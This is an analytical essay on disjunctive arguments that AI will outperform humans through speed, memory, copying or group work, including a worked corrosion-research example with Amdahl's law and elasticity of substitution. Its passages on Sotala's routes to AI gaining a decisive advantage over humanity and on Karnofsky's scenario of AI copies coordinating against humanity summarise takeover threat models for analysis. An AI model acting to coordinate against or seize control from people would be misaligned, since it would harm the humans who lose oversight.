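# Disjunctive Arguments for Machine Intelligence Advantage: When One Large Advantage Is Enough

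## The argument and where it comes from

A disjunctive argument is one whose conclusion follows if at least one of several listed claims is true. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) use this form to argue that machines will outperform humans. Computers run faster than brains and can hold more in memory. Anyone with the hardware can copy a program in moments, and many copies of one program may work together more smoothly than a crowd of people. Speed, memory, copying and group work are each a source of advantage, meaning a property of AI systems that might let them outperform humans. On the disjunctive view, even if three of these turn out to be worth almost nothing in practice, AI will still outperform humans if the fourth is large enough.

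A murder trial gives an everyday example. The prosecutor has evidence that the defendant killed a colleague to hide an embezzlement, out of jealousy over a co-worker, or in revenge for a blocked promotion. The jury may never learn which story is right, but each supports the same verdict. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the risks of advanced AI, quoted this example in *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc* (2008). According to the passage he quoted, lawyers tend to avoid closing speeches like this, even though at least one of the three stories is far more likely to be true than all three together. The stories also share an assumption, which matters for the AI argument too. They all assume that the defendant did the killing, so they are all false if he was in another city that night.

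The opposite form is a conjunctive argument, which needs all its claims to be true. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* explains that a conjunction is at most as probable as its least probable part, while a disjunction is at least as probable as its most probable part. If the three motives have probabilities of 30%, 20% and 10%, the chance that all three are true is at most 10%. The chance that at least one is true is between 30% and 60%, depending on how much they overlap.

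In the AI version, the bar is the level of performance, relative to a stated human comparison, that AI must reach for the conclusion to hold. A source of advantage is sufficient if it would lift AI over the bar by itself. It is illusory if it looks large but yields little or no gain on the work in question. The parity premise is the assumption that the AI does each step of the work about as well as a capable human. It corresponds to the defendant's presence at the scene, and the argument needs it because extra speed without parity mostly produces mistakes sooner.

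### The published versions

Yudkowsky wrote his post in December 2008, during a debate about a "hard takeoff", in which an AI goes from below human ability to far above it in perhaps less than a week. He offered three short arguments. First, he noted that computing power per dollar doubles steadily and asked what happens once computers do the research behind that doubling. Second, he argued that human brains are very similar in design to chimpanzee brains but human abilities are far greater, so ability must climb steeply in that region. Third, he pointed out that humans have only about four times the brain volume of chimpanzees, while an AI might suddenly acquire a thousand times as much hardware power. He called the arguments "to some extent disjunctive" because one can imagine that only one of them is true and a hard takeoff still occurs "for just that reason alone".

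He didn't think the slogans proved anything by themselves. He would work an argument out in detail, check that the details could fit together, and then see whether the whole argument could still be reduced to a slogan. If it could, that was some evidence that the argument would survive errors in its details. One reader complained that he kept giving reasons why a takeoff was possible and treating them as proof that it was inevitable. Another comment pointed out that bottlenose dolphins have brains about as large as ours and twice the volume of other dolphins', without a great gain in power. The dolphins count mainly against the hardware slogan and don't affect the research loop, and a disjunctive argument is meant to survive an objection to one of its parts. The complaint about inevitability is more serious, because listing three ways something could happen doesn't show that it's likely without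 an estimate of how probable each one is.

Only the hardware slogan describes a source of advantage. The research loop and the chimpanzee comparison are about how quickly minds get smarter, so this early version of the argument relied mostly on better reasoning as the advantage.

Four years later, *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) sorted the advantages of digital minds into four categories. Digital minds include both AI and "uploads", which are human minds running as software. Hardware advantages are greater speed and greater parallel power. Self-improvement advantages are the abilities to rewrite one's own algorithms, design new mental modules for particular kinds of problem, and edit out boredom or fatigue. Co-operative advantages are copying, co-operation without self-interest, clearer communication and the transfer of skills from one mind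 to another. The last category, human handicaps, covers the biases and social motives that distort human thinking and that a digital mind might lack. Some of the calculated gains are modest, such as the little over a month of extra thinking each year that a mind gains by running 10% faster than an equal rival.

Sotala also recorded what the advantages depend on, which is the most useful part of the paper for judging a disjunctive argument. The value of copies depends on whether they co-operate, and he thought copying might even be a disadvantage for uploads who got along no better than people do. Copying also requires enough hardware to run the copies. Nearly all the advantages other than hardware and copying require minds that are easy to understand and modify. Ease of modification is therefore a common cause that makes these advantages more likely to be real together or to fail together.

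In the same year, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon described outcomes that many different paths can lead to, which shifts attention toward the outcome and away from any particular path.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom listed ten advantages in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage that AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces. Five concern hardware. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor runs at roughly two billion cycles a second, seven orders of magnitude faster. Nerve signals travel at 120 metres a second or less, while optical links between processors work at the speed of light. Human working memory holds four or five chunks of information at a time. The other five concern software. For example, Bostrom imagined a billion copies of one program synchronising their databases, so that every copy has whatever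 any of them learned in the past hour. The hardware figures compare components, so they don't measure how much more work a machine would finish. Bostrom added that the brain's total computing power still compared favourably with that of digital computers at the time.

His book also divides superintelligence into three forms. A speed superintelligence does what a human does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds, and a quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans can't manage in practice. Katja Grace summarised the chapter for a reading group in *Superintelligence 5* (2014). The three forms differ in what Bostrom called direct reach, the tasks each is good at, but they have the same indirect reach, since each could eventually build the others. "One is enough" can therefore mean two things. Speed might be enough because fast work alone is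 a sufficient advantage, or because fast workers would go on to develop the other advantages. The second reading is much easier to satisfy, but it relies on better reasoning as well as speed.

Sotala took up the word "disjunctive" himself in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016). He was answering critics who said that the case for AI risk needs a long chain of events, each of which has to happen. His reply was that the scenarios contain several pathways, "each of which could be sufficient by itself". He gave four by which AI might gain a decisive advantage over humanity:

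- hardware gets ahead of software, so that the first good algorithm can run on a mass of cheap machines;
- machines design faster machines, which then design the next generation sooner;
- an AI designs a smarter AI, which designs a smarter one still;
- people hand over more and more of society's work to machines until the machines control it.

He stressed that these can combine. All four are routes to power, which are different from advantages over the brain. The last requires hardly any such advantage, since it could start with a machine that does a job almost as well as a person for less money. His later book chapter, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, keeps the same structure and subject.

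The exact claim that one large advantage is enough appears in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), which Rob Bensinger wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with extinction risk from AI. Its subject is "STEM AGI", roughly an AI with the general ability to reason about the hard sciences. The hypothesis that such an AI can quickly outperform humans "has a disjunctive character", Bensinger wrote, because many different advantages "individually suffice", even if the AI starts without the others. His examples include speed, mathematical ability and scalability.

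The most recent list comes mainly from researchers at Google DeepMind. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) ask how AI might develop after it reaches the level of a median human. They tabulate six advantages of digital over biological intelligence that grow with computing power: the speed of input and output, the speed of internal processing, memory, the ability to move between computers, lossless copying, and the sharing of learning experiences at high bandwidth. They estimate that effective computing power rises about tenfold a year, which is the rounded-down product of yearly gains of 1.5 times from better hardware, 2.5 times from more investment and 3 times from more efficient algorithms. Over a decade, that rate gives a factor of ten billion. Growth in computing power is therefore the main driver of all six advantages, so they would widen together if it continued,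 and a stall would slow them all.

Genewein and colleagues also name disadvantages. Analog computation, which the brain uses, could in principle be more energy efficient than digital computation. They also report an argument by N. Lawrence that humans' narrow communication channel forces them to form deep models and abstractions, which a machine with a wide channel might never need to develop. On that view, the wide channel, one of the six advantages, could also have a drawback.

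### How the lists line up

The three systematic lists overlap heavily once their entries are sorted by speed, memory, copying and group work.

| | Sotala | Bostrom, via AI Impacts | Genewein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Greater serial speed | Faster components; faster internal communication | Input and output speed; processing speed |
| Memory | Larger working memory | Storage capacity | Working memory and memorization |
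| Copying | Copyability | Duplicability | Lossless replication |
| Group work | Perfect co-operation; better communication; transfer of skills | Goal coordination; memory sharing | Sharing of learning experiences |
| Better reasoning | Better algorithms; new mental modules; freedom from human biases | New modules and algorithms; editability | No entry |
| Other | Editable motivation | More components; reliability, lifespan and sensors | Movement between computers |

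Some of the placements are debatable. Sotala treated the transfer of skills as a special case of copying because it means copying part of a mind. Extra components could add to speed, memory or reasoning, depending on their use. The last column has a blank because Genewein and colleagues' table of advantages has no row for smarter AI, though they discuss it at length elsewhere in their report.

### Who claims that one advantage is enough

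Although the lists overlap, neither Bostrom's passage on ten advantages nor the table in *From AGI to ASI* includes a claim that any single advantage would be enough. Genewein and colleagues conclude from the advantages taken together that AI is unlikely to plateau near human intelligence, at least if one counts AI collectives.

The same goes for several popular statements of the case. *Plenty of Room Above Us*, a chapter of an introductory e-book, lists speed, serial depth, computational resources, rationality and editability as ways in which machines could surpass us, without ranking them or testing any of them alone. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) lists speed, memory, storage, editability and the ease of adding hardware, and concludes that "all of this" makes a long stall at the human level much less likely. *Won't machines be fundamentally uncreative, or otherwise fatally flawed?*, from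 the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes minds that have vast memories, copy themselves thousands of times, think ten thousand times faster than a human and also reason better. An opponent with all of these advantages would be formidable, but the description doesn't indicate how much any one of them would matter alone.

Sotala's 2012 paper mostly lists advantages, but it suggests that one of them, better reasoning, might be enough on its own. He wrote that a mind able to design new modules for itself might eventually outperform biological minds in any domain, even without any hardware advantage. He also remarked that a slightly faster mind would outcompete an otherwise equal one, but this claim is weaker than it looks because it only covers minds that are equal in everything except speed.

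Grace came nearer to the strong claim when she wrote that some of Bostrom's advantages would be "pretty transformative on their own", and asked readers to imagine a world where people could be replicated cheaply and perfectly with their skills intact. But "transformative" is a loose standard, and she didn't say which advantages fail to meet it. Bensinger's MIRI essay is therefore the clearest general statement that single advantages are enough, though one of its examples, mathematical ability, is a kind of better reasoning.

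### Why better reasoning stands apart

Better reasoning is on most of the lists, but it is left out of the four here, mainly because including it would make the argument too easy. An AI that reasoned better than the best humans about everything would meet almost any standard more or less by definition, and the only dispute left would be whether anyone can build one. A person who doubts that can reject the whole case in one step. The disjunctive argument is new to that person only if AI could outperform humans while reasoning no better than a capable human.

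In practice, it is also hard to ask what a given amount of better reasoning would be worth. Speed and the number of copies can be multiplied by ten, but Grace pointed out that there is no obvious way to do that with the quality of a mind.

Several writers have made the case without assuming that AI reasons better than humans. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay by Holden Karnofsky published on Cold Takes, assumes AI systems with roughly human abilities and examines what they could do through numbers alone. Karnofsky drew on a model in which training an AI takes far more computing power than running it. On his estimate, whoever trained the first human-level system could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each, equal to roughly 5–10% of the world's working-age population. He considered that a threat to civilisation "even if we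 assume that AIs will basically have similar capabilities to humans". The essay also assumes that the copies coordinate against humanity, so its argument depends on both copying and coordination and doesn't show that either would be enough by itself.

Dwarkesh Patel applied the argument to companies in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), which he developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. Patel argued that people focus on how smart individual models will be and overlook collective advantages that have "nothing to do with raw IQ". A firm could copy its best engineer, or a whole team that works well together, and a central AI could absorb what every copy learned. He gave only a 25% chance that this picture is roughly right. He too combines several advantages, and he assumes AI workers that can already do basically anything a human can, which is the strongest form of the parity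 premise.

MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), argue from quantity. In their simple model, about a thousand times more AI research effort would bring more than a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. They project that research capability will grow at least ten-billion-fold in the ten years after AI reaches human parity, and they treat AI's special advantages as an additional consideration. The projected growth combines more computing power with more efficient algorithms, so it doesn't isolate what copies of an unchanged AI would achieve or show that quantity alone is sufficient.

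The argument assumes only human-level reasoning, which already understates what AI can do in parts of mathematics. Genewein and colleagues mention AI runs that constructed a blowup proof for a version of the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and produced candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are. In these areas, an advantage that is sufficient with human-level reasoning meets a stricter condition than necessary.

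Advantages in memory and speed are not perfectly separate from better reasoning. Bostrom suggested that a larger working memory might let a mind grasp intuitively what people can only work out by laborious calculation, which would be an improvement in reasoning. Genewein and colleagues class parallel lines of thought under processing speed, although considering more options at once could improve the answer as well as produce it sooner. A fair estimate of the value of memory or speed alone has to leave out these gains in reasoning, or at least count them separately.

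## Writing the argument out so that it can be checked

The disjunctive argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The shared premises hold. A shared premise is a claim that must be true for any of the listed sources to count, and the main one is the parity premise.
2. At least one source (speed, memory, copying or group work) is sufficient.
3. If the shared premises hold and at least one source is sufficient, AI clears the bar.
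4. So AI clears the bar.

The argument is valid, meaning that its conclusion must be true if all its premises are. If copying is the sufficient source, the conclusion follows from premises 1 and 3. The same holds for speed, memory or group work, so nobody has to know which source is sufficient.

Premise 3 follows almost directly from the definition of "sufficient". It could fail only if the other sources did harm, for instance if a thousand copies of an AI got in each other's way. The owner could usually avoid that by running fewer copies.

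The dispute is therefore over premises 1 and 2. A sceptic can defeat the whole argument by refuting one shared premise, or by showing that none of the four sources is sufficient, which takes four separate refutations. Supporters must defend every shared premise but only one source.

It therefore matters which requirements the advantages share. They all require parity and access to the tools and data that the work calls for, since neither a fast mind nor a large group of minds can do chemistry without a laboratory. But only copying requires the hardware to run a thousand copies. Someone who expects hardware to be scarce has an objection to the claim that copying is sufficient, but still has to answer the claim that memory is sufficient.

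The argument is also valid only if it uses the same standard of comparison throughout. If speed would let AI outperform a single expert, it doesn't follow that AI will outperform humanity.

### Three ways to read a list

A list of advantages can support a conclusion in three ways, and writers don't always make clear which they mean. Suppose the conclusion requires ten times the output of a good human team. In the first way, each source of advantage is sufficient on its own. Speed alone might multiply output by 12 and copying alone by 15, so the conclusion would still hold if one of these turned out not to apply. Strictly, the disjunctive argument needs only one such source, but having others makes the conclusion less dependent on any one of them.

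The sources might also be enough only in combination. Speed might double output, memory might multiply it by 1.5, copying by 3 and group work by 1.2. If these gains multiply, the total is 10.8, which is above the bar. Without memory, the total falls to 7.2, which is below it. No single source is sufficient, and the argument is really conjunctive, because it fails if any one of the four gains is illusory.

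Or the sources may be evidence for a single further claim, such as that the human brain is far from the best possible thinking machine. The gap in speed between neurons and transistors could make this claim more believable even if faster thinking turned out to help little in research.

Philosophers of religion have argued over a similar distinction. In *God and Philosophy* (1966), Antony Flew criticised people who admit that a proof of God's existence fails but still want to count it towards a larger case. He compared such proofs to leaky buckets: if one can't hold water, ten of them won't do any better. Alasdair MacIntyre had remarked in 1959 that three fallacious arguments are no better than one.

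Richard Swinburne (2004), in *The Existence of God*, quotes both remarks and gives two replies. The first is that two failed proofs can combine into a good one. Neither the premise that all students have long hair nor the premise that Smith is a student proves on its own that Smith has long hair, but together they do. The second is that evidence can combine in the same way. Smith has blood on his hands, he stood to gain from Mrs Jones's death, and he was near the scene at the time. None of these facts alone makes it probable that he murdered her, but all three together may.

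Swinburne distinguishes evidence that raises the probability of a hypothesis from evidence that makes it more probable than not. If *h* is the hypothesis, *e* the new evidence and *k* what we knew already, the weaker condition is P(*h* | *e* & *k*) > P(*h* | *k*) and the stronger one is P(*h* | *e* & *k*) > ½. Several items that each meet only the weaker condition can jointly meet the stronger one. Suppose a hundred people could have killed Mrs Jones, so the probability that Smith did it starts at 1%, and each of three facts is ten times as likely if he is guilty as if he is innocent. If the facts are otherwise unrelated, one of them raises the probability to about 9%, two to about 50% and all three to about 91%.

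Flew's objection succeeds if every source on the list falls short. If speed, memory, copying and group work are each insufficient, then "at least one is sufficient" is false, and adding ten more insufficient sources won't make it true. The sources might still be sufficient together, or the list might be good evidence for something else, but a writer who argues either of these instead has given up the claim that one advantage is enough.

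Graham Oppy (2006), in *Graham Oppy on the Cumulative Case for God*, an extract from his book *Arguing About Gods*, argues that if every argument in a collection is defective, joining them with "or" produces another defective argument, and if one of them is sound, adding the others only makes it longer. This is right for a reader who knows which arguments are sound, but a reader who is unsure about all of them gains from having four, since only one has to be sound.

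Oppy thinks talk of a cumulative case makes more sense when the arguments offer evidence rather than proof. But he holds that the only interesting question is then how well all the relevant evidence supports the claim, and that a carefully selected part of it settles little. A list of advantages alone is such a selection, so if the advantages are treated as evidence, the disadvantages that Genewein and colleagues mention, such as the possible energy savings of analog computation, should be weighed with them.

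An argument presented as a list may also be a chain of dependent steps. Stephen Law (2017), in *A 'cumulative case' for the existence of God?*, imagines a prosecutor who argues that someone killed Johnson, that the killer was human, had two legs, spoke English and wore clothes, and finally that the killer was McLatchie. Every step except the last is very secure, but without the last step the case against McLatchie is worthless. A genuine cumulative case can survive the loss of one part. Someone arguing for machine advantage can make the prosecutor's mistake by dwelling on clock speeds and perfect copying, which hardly anyone disputes, and saying too little about parity.

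### Choosing the bar

The claim "AI will outperform humans" is too vague to test. A testable version has to specify the humans, the tools they may use, the tasks, and whether performance is measured by time, quality or cost. It also has to define what counts as the AI. If the AI is a single instance, meaning one running copy of a model, then by definition copying can't give it an advantage. Genewein and colleagues allow a single superintelligence to consist of millions of instances.

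Genewein and colleagues call a system superintelligent only if, on virtually all tasks of human interest, it reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work for ten years on a single problem, and does so in a tenth of the time or less. With 20,000 experts, the humans put in 200,000 person-years of work, and the AI has at most one year to do better. Genewein and colleagues apply this standard to AI as a whole and don't require any single advantage to meet it.

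| Bar | The human side | Its tools | What one source would have to achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single expert | One capable specialist | The specialist's usual ones | Very little: at parity, a modest gain in speed is enough on many tasks |
| Large firm | Thousands of people with different skills | The firm's software, equipment and laboratories | Match the range of skills as well as the hours worked |
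| Genewein and colleagues' collective | Tens of thousands of experts for ten years | The technology of 2010 | Beat them at almost anything within a year |
| Humanity with its tools | Everyone | Everything, possibly including AI | Leave people with nothing useful to add |

Genewein and colleagues set the 2010 limit because a bar that lets people use any tool keeps rising as their technology improves. In the extreme case, people could meet any challenge by building a superintelligence and asking it for the answer. Genewein and colleagues also consider a "human obsolescence" bar, which AI clears when a large group of people working with it does no better than the AI alone. They judge this bar to be higher than their own, perhaps by a lot, and don't adopt it. A comparison with humanity and all its tools comes close to the obsolescence bar once those tools include AI.

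The choice of bar can decide the argument before the evidence is examined. If the bar is a single expert, the disjunctive conclusion is almost trivial, since an AI that equals the expert at every step and works slightly faster already exceeds it. If the bar is humanity with its own AI, each source of advantage would have to be enormous. The large firm and the ten-year collective are more informative tests because it isn't obvious in advance whether speed or copying alone would be enough.

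A large advantage must also be relevant to the conclusion it is meant to support. John Danaher made this point in a 2013 post for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), after going through Sotala's list. He called the claim that AI would have decisive advantages over humans the "Decisive Advantage Thesis", and asked what it was supposed to support. One candidate was an intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever smarter machines, and another was the doomsday argument, in which a vastly more powerful AI with hostile goals defeats us. Danaher found the links to both "a little sketchy", because the advantages have to be of a kind that would lead to the outcome in question. Self-improvement bears most directly on the explosion, and he could see how better co-operation would help the doomsday argument. An AI with perfect recall of every court judgment might outperform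 any law firm at finding precedents without being any better at designing computer chips.

On Danaher's account of the explosion, machines must be better than humans in *all* the key mental abilities needed to design intelligent machines. This is a problem for the disjunctive argument, because a single advantage would then never be enough. The parity premise provides a possible answer. A machine that equals human designers in every other respect and greatly exceeds them in one may well be the better designer overall, although how much better depends on how much of the work that one ability affects.

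### What every branch presupposes

Alexander Kruel, writing as XiXiDu, objected to disjunctive arguments about AI in *Is an Intelligence Explosion a Disjunctive or Conjunctive Event?* (2011). He was criticising the Singularity Institute (later MIRI), whose supporters maintained that many independent lines of reasoning led to the same danger. Kruel's example was the prediction that Mary is going to buy one of the thousands of products in the supermarket. This sounds disjunctive if we list reasons she might buy something, such as being hungry, being thirsty or needing a new coffee machine, since any of these would be enough. It sounds conjunctive if we list the conditions that she has money, that she has some needs and that the supermarket is open, since all of these must hold. Kruel added that he didn't even know whether Mary was a human or a dog. He wrote that a prediction is "only at most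 as probable as its basic requirements".

One commenter replied that the choice between disjunctive and conjunctive is a false one, because logic allows us to write any such claim either way. Mary's case shows how:

- (money AND open AND hungry) OR (money AND open AND thirsty) OR (money AND open AND needs a coffee machine)
- money AND open AND (hungry OR thirsty OR needs a coffee machine)

The two lines are true in the same circumstances, so they have the same probability. Describing a prediction as disjunctive or conjunctive doesn't change how likely it is. Kruel's own post opens with a remark by Holden Karnofsky, then a critic of the Institute, that one can rephrase any prediction so that it sounds like a product of indefinitely many conjunctions.

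The reply doesn't remove Kruel's ceiling, though, which is easier to see in the second line. If there is a 50% chance that Mary has money and the shop is open, and a 90% chance that she then wants something, the chance of a purchase is 45%. Further reasons to want something could raise this to at most 50%. Another commenter recommended rewriting arguments in this second form to find out how conjunctive they are. The argument for machine advantage then becomes "shared premises AND (speed OR memory OR copying OR group work)", where each term in the brackets stands for the claim that the source is sufficient. Adding more terms to the brackets can't make up for doubt about the shared premises.

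Kruel also argued that precise definitions of "artificial general intelligence" and "explosive recursive self-improvement" would expand into many statements, all of which have to be true, and that this would lower the overall probability. This part of his case is weaker, because a longer list lowers the probability only when it includes a requirement that people had overlooked. Expanding "Mary has money" into "Mary owns a purse", "the purse is in her bag" and "there is cash in the purse" doesn't make her any less likely to be able to pay. As one reader told Kruel, he hadn't said which requirements the danger depends on, so he had shown only that the risk might be low.

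The argument from speed, memory, copying and group work also doesn't need one of Kruel's two presuppositions, the explosive self-improvement assumed by all the scenarios he was criticising. It assumes an AI that reasons no better than a capable human and never improves itself. It still needs his other presupposition, that general AI is possible, but only in the form of the parity premise, which is narrower and easier to test.

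### Does AI match a capable human?

By late 2026 the parity premise was true of some kinds of work and doubtful for others. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research problems from experts across theoretical physics, each with an answer that is easy to check and hard to guess. A world expert would typically need about a day or less to solve one, and specialists in neighbouring fields considerably longer. One problem adapts a calculation about black holes and their radiation from five spacetime dimensions to four. It took one of the physicists behind the original calculation about a day, and the team estimates that the few other people with the right background would have needed several days.

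OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems with web access and no human hints, at an average cost of about $2.33. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 solved 46. Without web access, both solved 46, which suggests that they had memorised much of the literature. Several of Astra's answers looked wrong until the experts found mistakes in their own solutions. No system solved the remaining problem, which gave a curve and asked for an equation that would generate it.

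Chandra and colleagues ran each system only once on each version of the test and graded only final answers. They also couldn't rule out leaks, because some experts had used AI on their own problems. But a result of 49 out of 50 leaves little doubt that AI can do calculations of this type. Low scores on other physics tests are weak evidence against this, since *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) had experts regrade the answers and found that leading benchmarks had faulty grading and were close to saturation.

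Parity depends on which model is tested. In the same test, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 34 problems, and two models with downloadable weights, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM 5.3, solved 27 and 21. On the black-hole problem, Gemini and GLM used formulas that hold only in five dimensions, an error that Chandra and colleagues count among those an expert might find obvious. So a claim about what "AI" could do with more speed or more copies has to specify the model.

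AI's best results in mathematics are well beyond what a capable human could do. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found working with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers and was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs the day after the announcement. AI had already proved the weaker quasi-Riemann hypothesis by October, and human experts have worked through that proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). Chandra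 and colleagues note that some of the people who prompted AI agents to solve open problems in mathematics had no formal mathematical training.

All these tasks came with a clear question and a definite standard of success. Riemann posed his hypothesis in 1859, so seeing that it was worth proving didn't require good judgement in 2026. Most research doesn't start from such a question. Chandra and colleagues point out that a concrete calculation in physics comes only after someone has built a theory, chosen a question about it and put that question in a form that can be calculated. In their experience, current agents aren't adept at replacing a problem that proves too hard with a simpler one that is just as interesting, as good researchers do. They also found that agents asked for new problems tend to concentrate on details that a physicist might find dull. They conclude that human experts still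 have to set the direction.

This is evidence against parity on open-ended work, but it is much weaker than the evidence for parity on calculations. Chandra and colleagues say that they are reporting their own experiences and conversations, that they couldn't quantify them, and that other researchers might have had different ones. *PHYRD* (2026) is an attempt to measure part of the gap. It has 63 problems that involve deriving published results and 43 that involve working out what follows when the theoretical conditions change. It includes the second set because a problem can be as hard as real research without testing whether a system can extend a theory. The remaining failures involve theoretical structure and missing arguments as well as algebra. However, the 43 problems specify the change, so they don't test whether a system would have thought of making it.

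The parity premise is therefore not yet secure as a claim about every step of a research project. Supporters could restrict the conclusion to well-posed work, where the best systems easily meet the premise, but the conclusion would then cover much less than research as a whole. They could also leave the choice of problems to people, but that choice would then become a bottleneck that limits the total gain, because a physicist doesn't choose problems any faster when the calculations take minutes.

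Performance above parity distorts the test in the opposite direction, because crediting a result like the Riemann proof to speed or copying alone would be a mistake. Assuming exact parity is the fairest way to value the four sources.

### A research project as a test case

A simple example lets us compare the sources on the same work. Suppose a researcher spends a year testing whether a new coating protects steel from salt water. She spends 60% of the year, or 219 days, on thinking and writing, which includes reading earlier work, planning the tests, analysing the results and drafting the paper. The other 40%, or 146 days, goes on experiments in which steel samples sit in tanks. Their length is fixed because corrosion takes the same time whoever designed the test. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume she does no useful thinking while the samples are in the tanks.

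Now an AI takes over the project. It has the same laboratory and a technician to handle the samples, so access isn't a problem. By the parity premise, it thinks and writes as well as she does. At first it also works at her pace, has her memory and runs as a single instance. With none of the four advantages, the AI needs a year and produces an equally good paper. If we then add one advantage and change nothing else, any time saved or improvement in the paper must come from that advantage.

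The 60/40 split is an illustrative assumption, and real projects vary widely. The *TheoPhysEval* problems consist almost entirely of thinking and computing, while a study of how a drug affects survival over five years consists mostly of waiting.

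## Testing whether one large advantage is enough

Suppose the AI that took over the corrosion project thinks 100 times faster than the researcher it replaced but has no other advantage. The 219 days of thinking and writing shrink to just over two. The steel still needs 146 days in salt water, so the project takes 148 days instead of 365, which is about 2.5 times as fast. Making the AI another thousand times faster would save only about two more days.

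This is Amdahl's law, which the computer engineer Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967 for programs that can use extra processors on only part of their work. In the form that Sotala gives, it says:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

Here f is the share of the work that gets faster, and n is how many times faster it gets. For the corrosion project, f is 0.6 and n is 100, which gives an overall speedup of 2.46. However large n becomes, the speedup never exceeds 1/(1 − f), which is 2.5 for this project. If thinking made up 99% of the project, the same AI would finish it about 50 times faster. Whether a 100-fold advantage is enough therefore depends as much on the work as on the AI.

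Whether one large advantage is enough also depends on the standard the AI has to meet. To publish before a single expert, it needs a speedup much smaller than a factor of 2.5. Genewein and colleagues require a superintelligence to finish in a tenth of the time or less, and an AI that thinks 100 times faster can do that only if thinking makes up at least 91% of the work. If thinking makes up less than 90%, no increase in thinking speed is enough.

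### Doing more instead of finishing sooner

Amdahl's formula assumes that the job stays the same size. The computer scientist John Gustafson replied in 1988 that people with more computing power usually take on larger problems. As Sotala explains the reply, the part of a problem that can use many processors grows as people add data, while the rest stays about the same. For example, a weather service with a faster computer can calculate tomorrow's forecast on a finer grid in the same amount of time.

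In the corrosion project, the AI could spend the full 219 days thinking and do 100 times as much thinking as the researcher did. In one year, it would do work that would take her 21,900 days of thinking and 146 days of experiments, or about 60 times what she managed. Amdahl's law gives a speedup of 2.5 for the same AI because it measures how long a fixed job takes, while Gustafson's version measures how much work fits into a fixed time.

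The figure of 60 matters only if the extra thinking improves the paper. The AI could simulate the coating atom by atom or analyse the results in ten different ways, but this probably wouldn't make the paper 60 times better. It would do better to take on more projects, working on some while the samples for others soak. Each project needs about 2.2 days of thought, so the AI could complete about 167 a year if it had space for about 67 sets of samples at once and enough technicians to handle them. A human researcher with unlimited tanks could also overlap her projects, but she would finish only 1.7 a year. The AI therefore keeps its full 100-fold advantage in the number of papers, even though each paper still takes 148 days.

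A fixed delay always limits how soon a result arrives. It limits the number of results only if nobody can enlarge the laboratory.

### How easily one input replaces another

Amdahl's law also assumes that thinking can't replace any of the waiting. In practice it often can, up to a point. A researcher who designs a test more carefully may need fewer samples, or may find that an old study already contains half the data. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of another. For two equally weighted inputs, such as thinking (L) and laboratory capacity (K), the usual formula is:

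output = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The table shows how output changes when thinking increases and laboratory capacity stays the same. The elasticity is σ, and both inputs and the output start at 1.

| Elasticity (σ) | What it means | Output with 100 times the thinking | Output with unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | Either input can fully replace the other | About 50 | No limit |
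| 1 (the "Cobb-Douglas" case) | Each doubling of thinking raises output by the same 41% | 10 | No limit |
| 0.83 | Extra thinking keeps helping for a long time, but less and less | 6 | 32 |
| 0.5 | Extra thinking soon adds almost nothing | About 2 | 2 |
| 0 | Both inputs are strictly required, like bicycle frames and wheels | 1 | 1 |

The row for an elasticity of 0.5 is Amdahl's law again, for a project that is half thinking and half waiting. Below an elasticity of 1, the fixed input always limits output, though the limit may be high. Suppose the AI must produce ten times the output of a good human team. At an elasticity of 1, a 100-fold advantage is just enough. At 0.83, the AI would need about an 800-fold advantage, and at 0.5 no advantage would be large enough.

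The equal weights matter as much as the elasticity. For a laboratory with a thousand idle instruments and one overworked scientist, the formula with equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5 implies that hiring any number of colleagues could at most double output, which is absurd. Thinking is the scarce input there, so it should have most of the weight. Anyone who uses the formula to predict a ceiling therefore also assumes something about which input is scarce today.

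### Would limited computing power hold back AI research?

The most thoroughly argued case is AI research. It needs cognitive labour, such as thinking and programming, and computing power for experiments, in which researchers train trial models to see what works. A company whose AI systems could do research as well as its human staff could greatly increase the labour by running the systems faster or making more copies. The dispute is about how much the extra labour would achieve without more computing power for experiments.

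Writers at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, thought that the two inputs probably couldn't replace each other easily, citing an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity between labour and capital in American manufacturing. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, calculates that with this estimate and equal weights, even an unlimited supply of brilliant AI researchers would make algorithms improve only about six times faster. Other economic estimates imply limits of between about 2 and 100 times.

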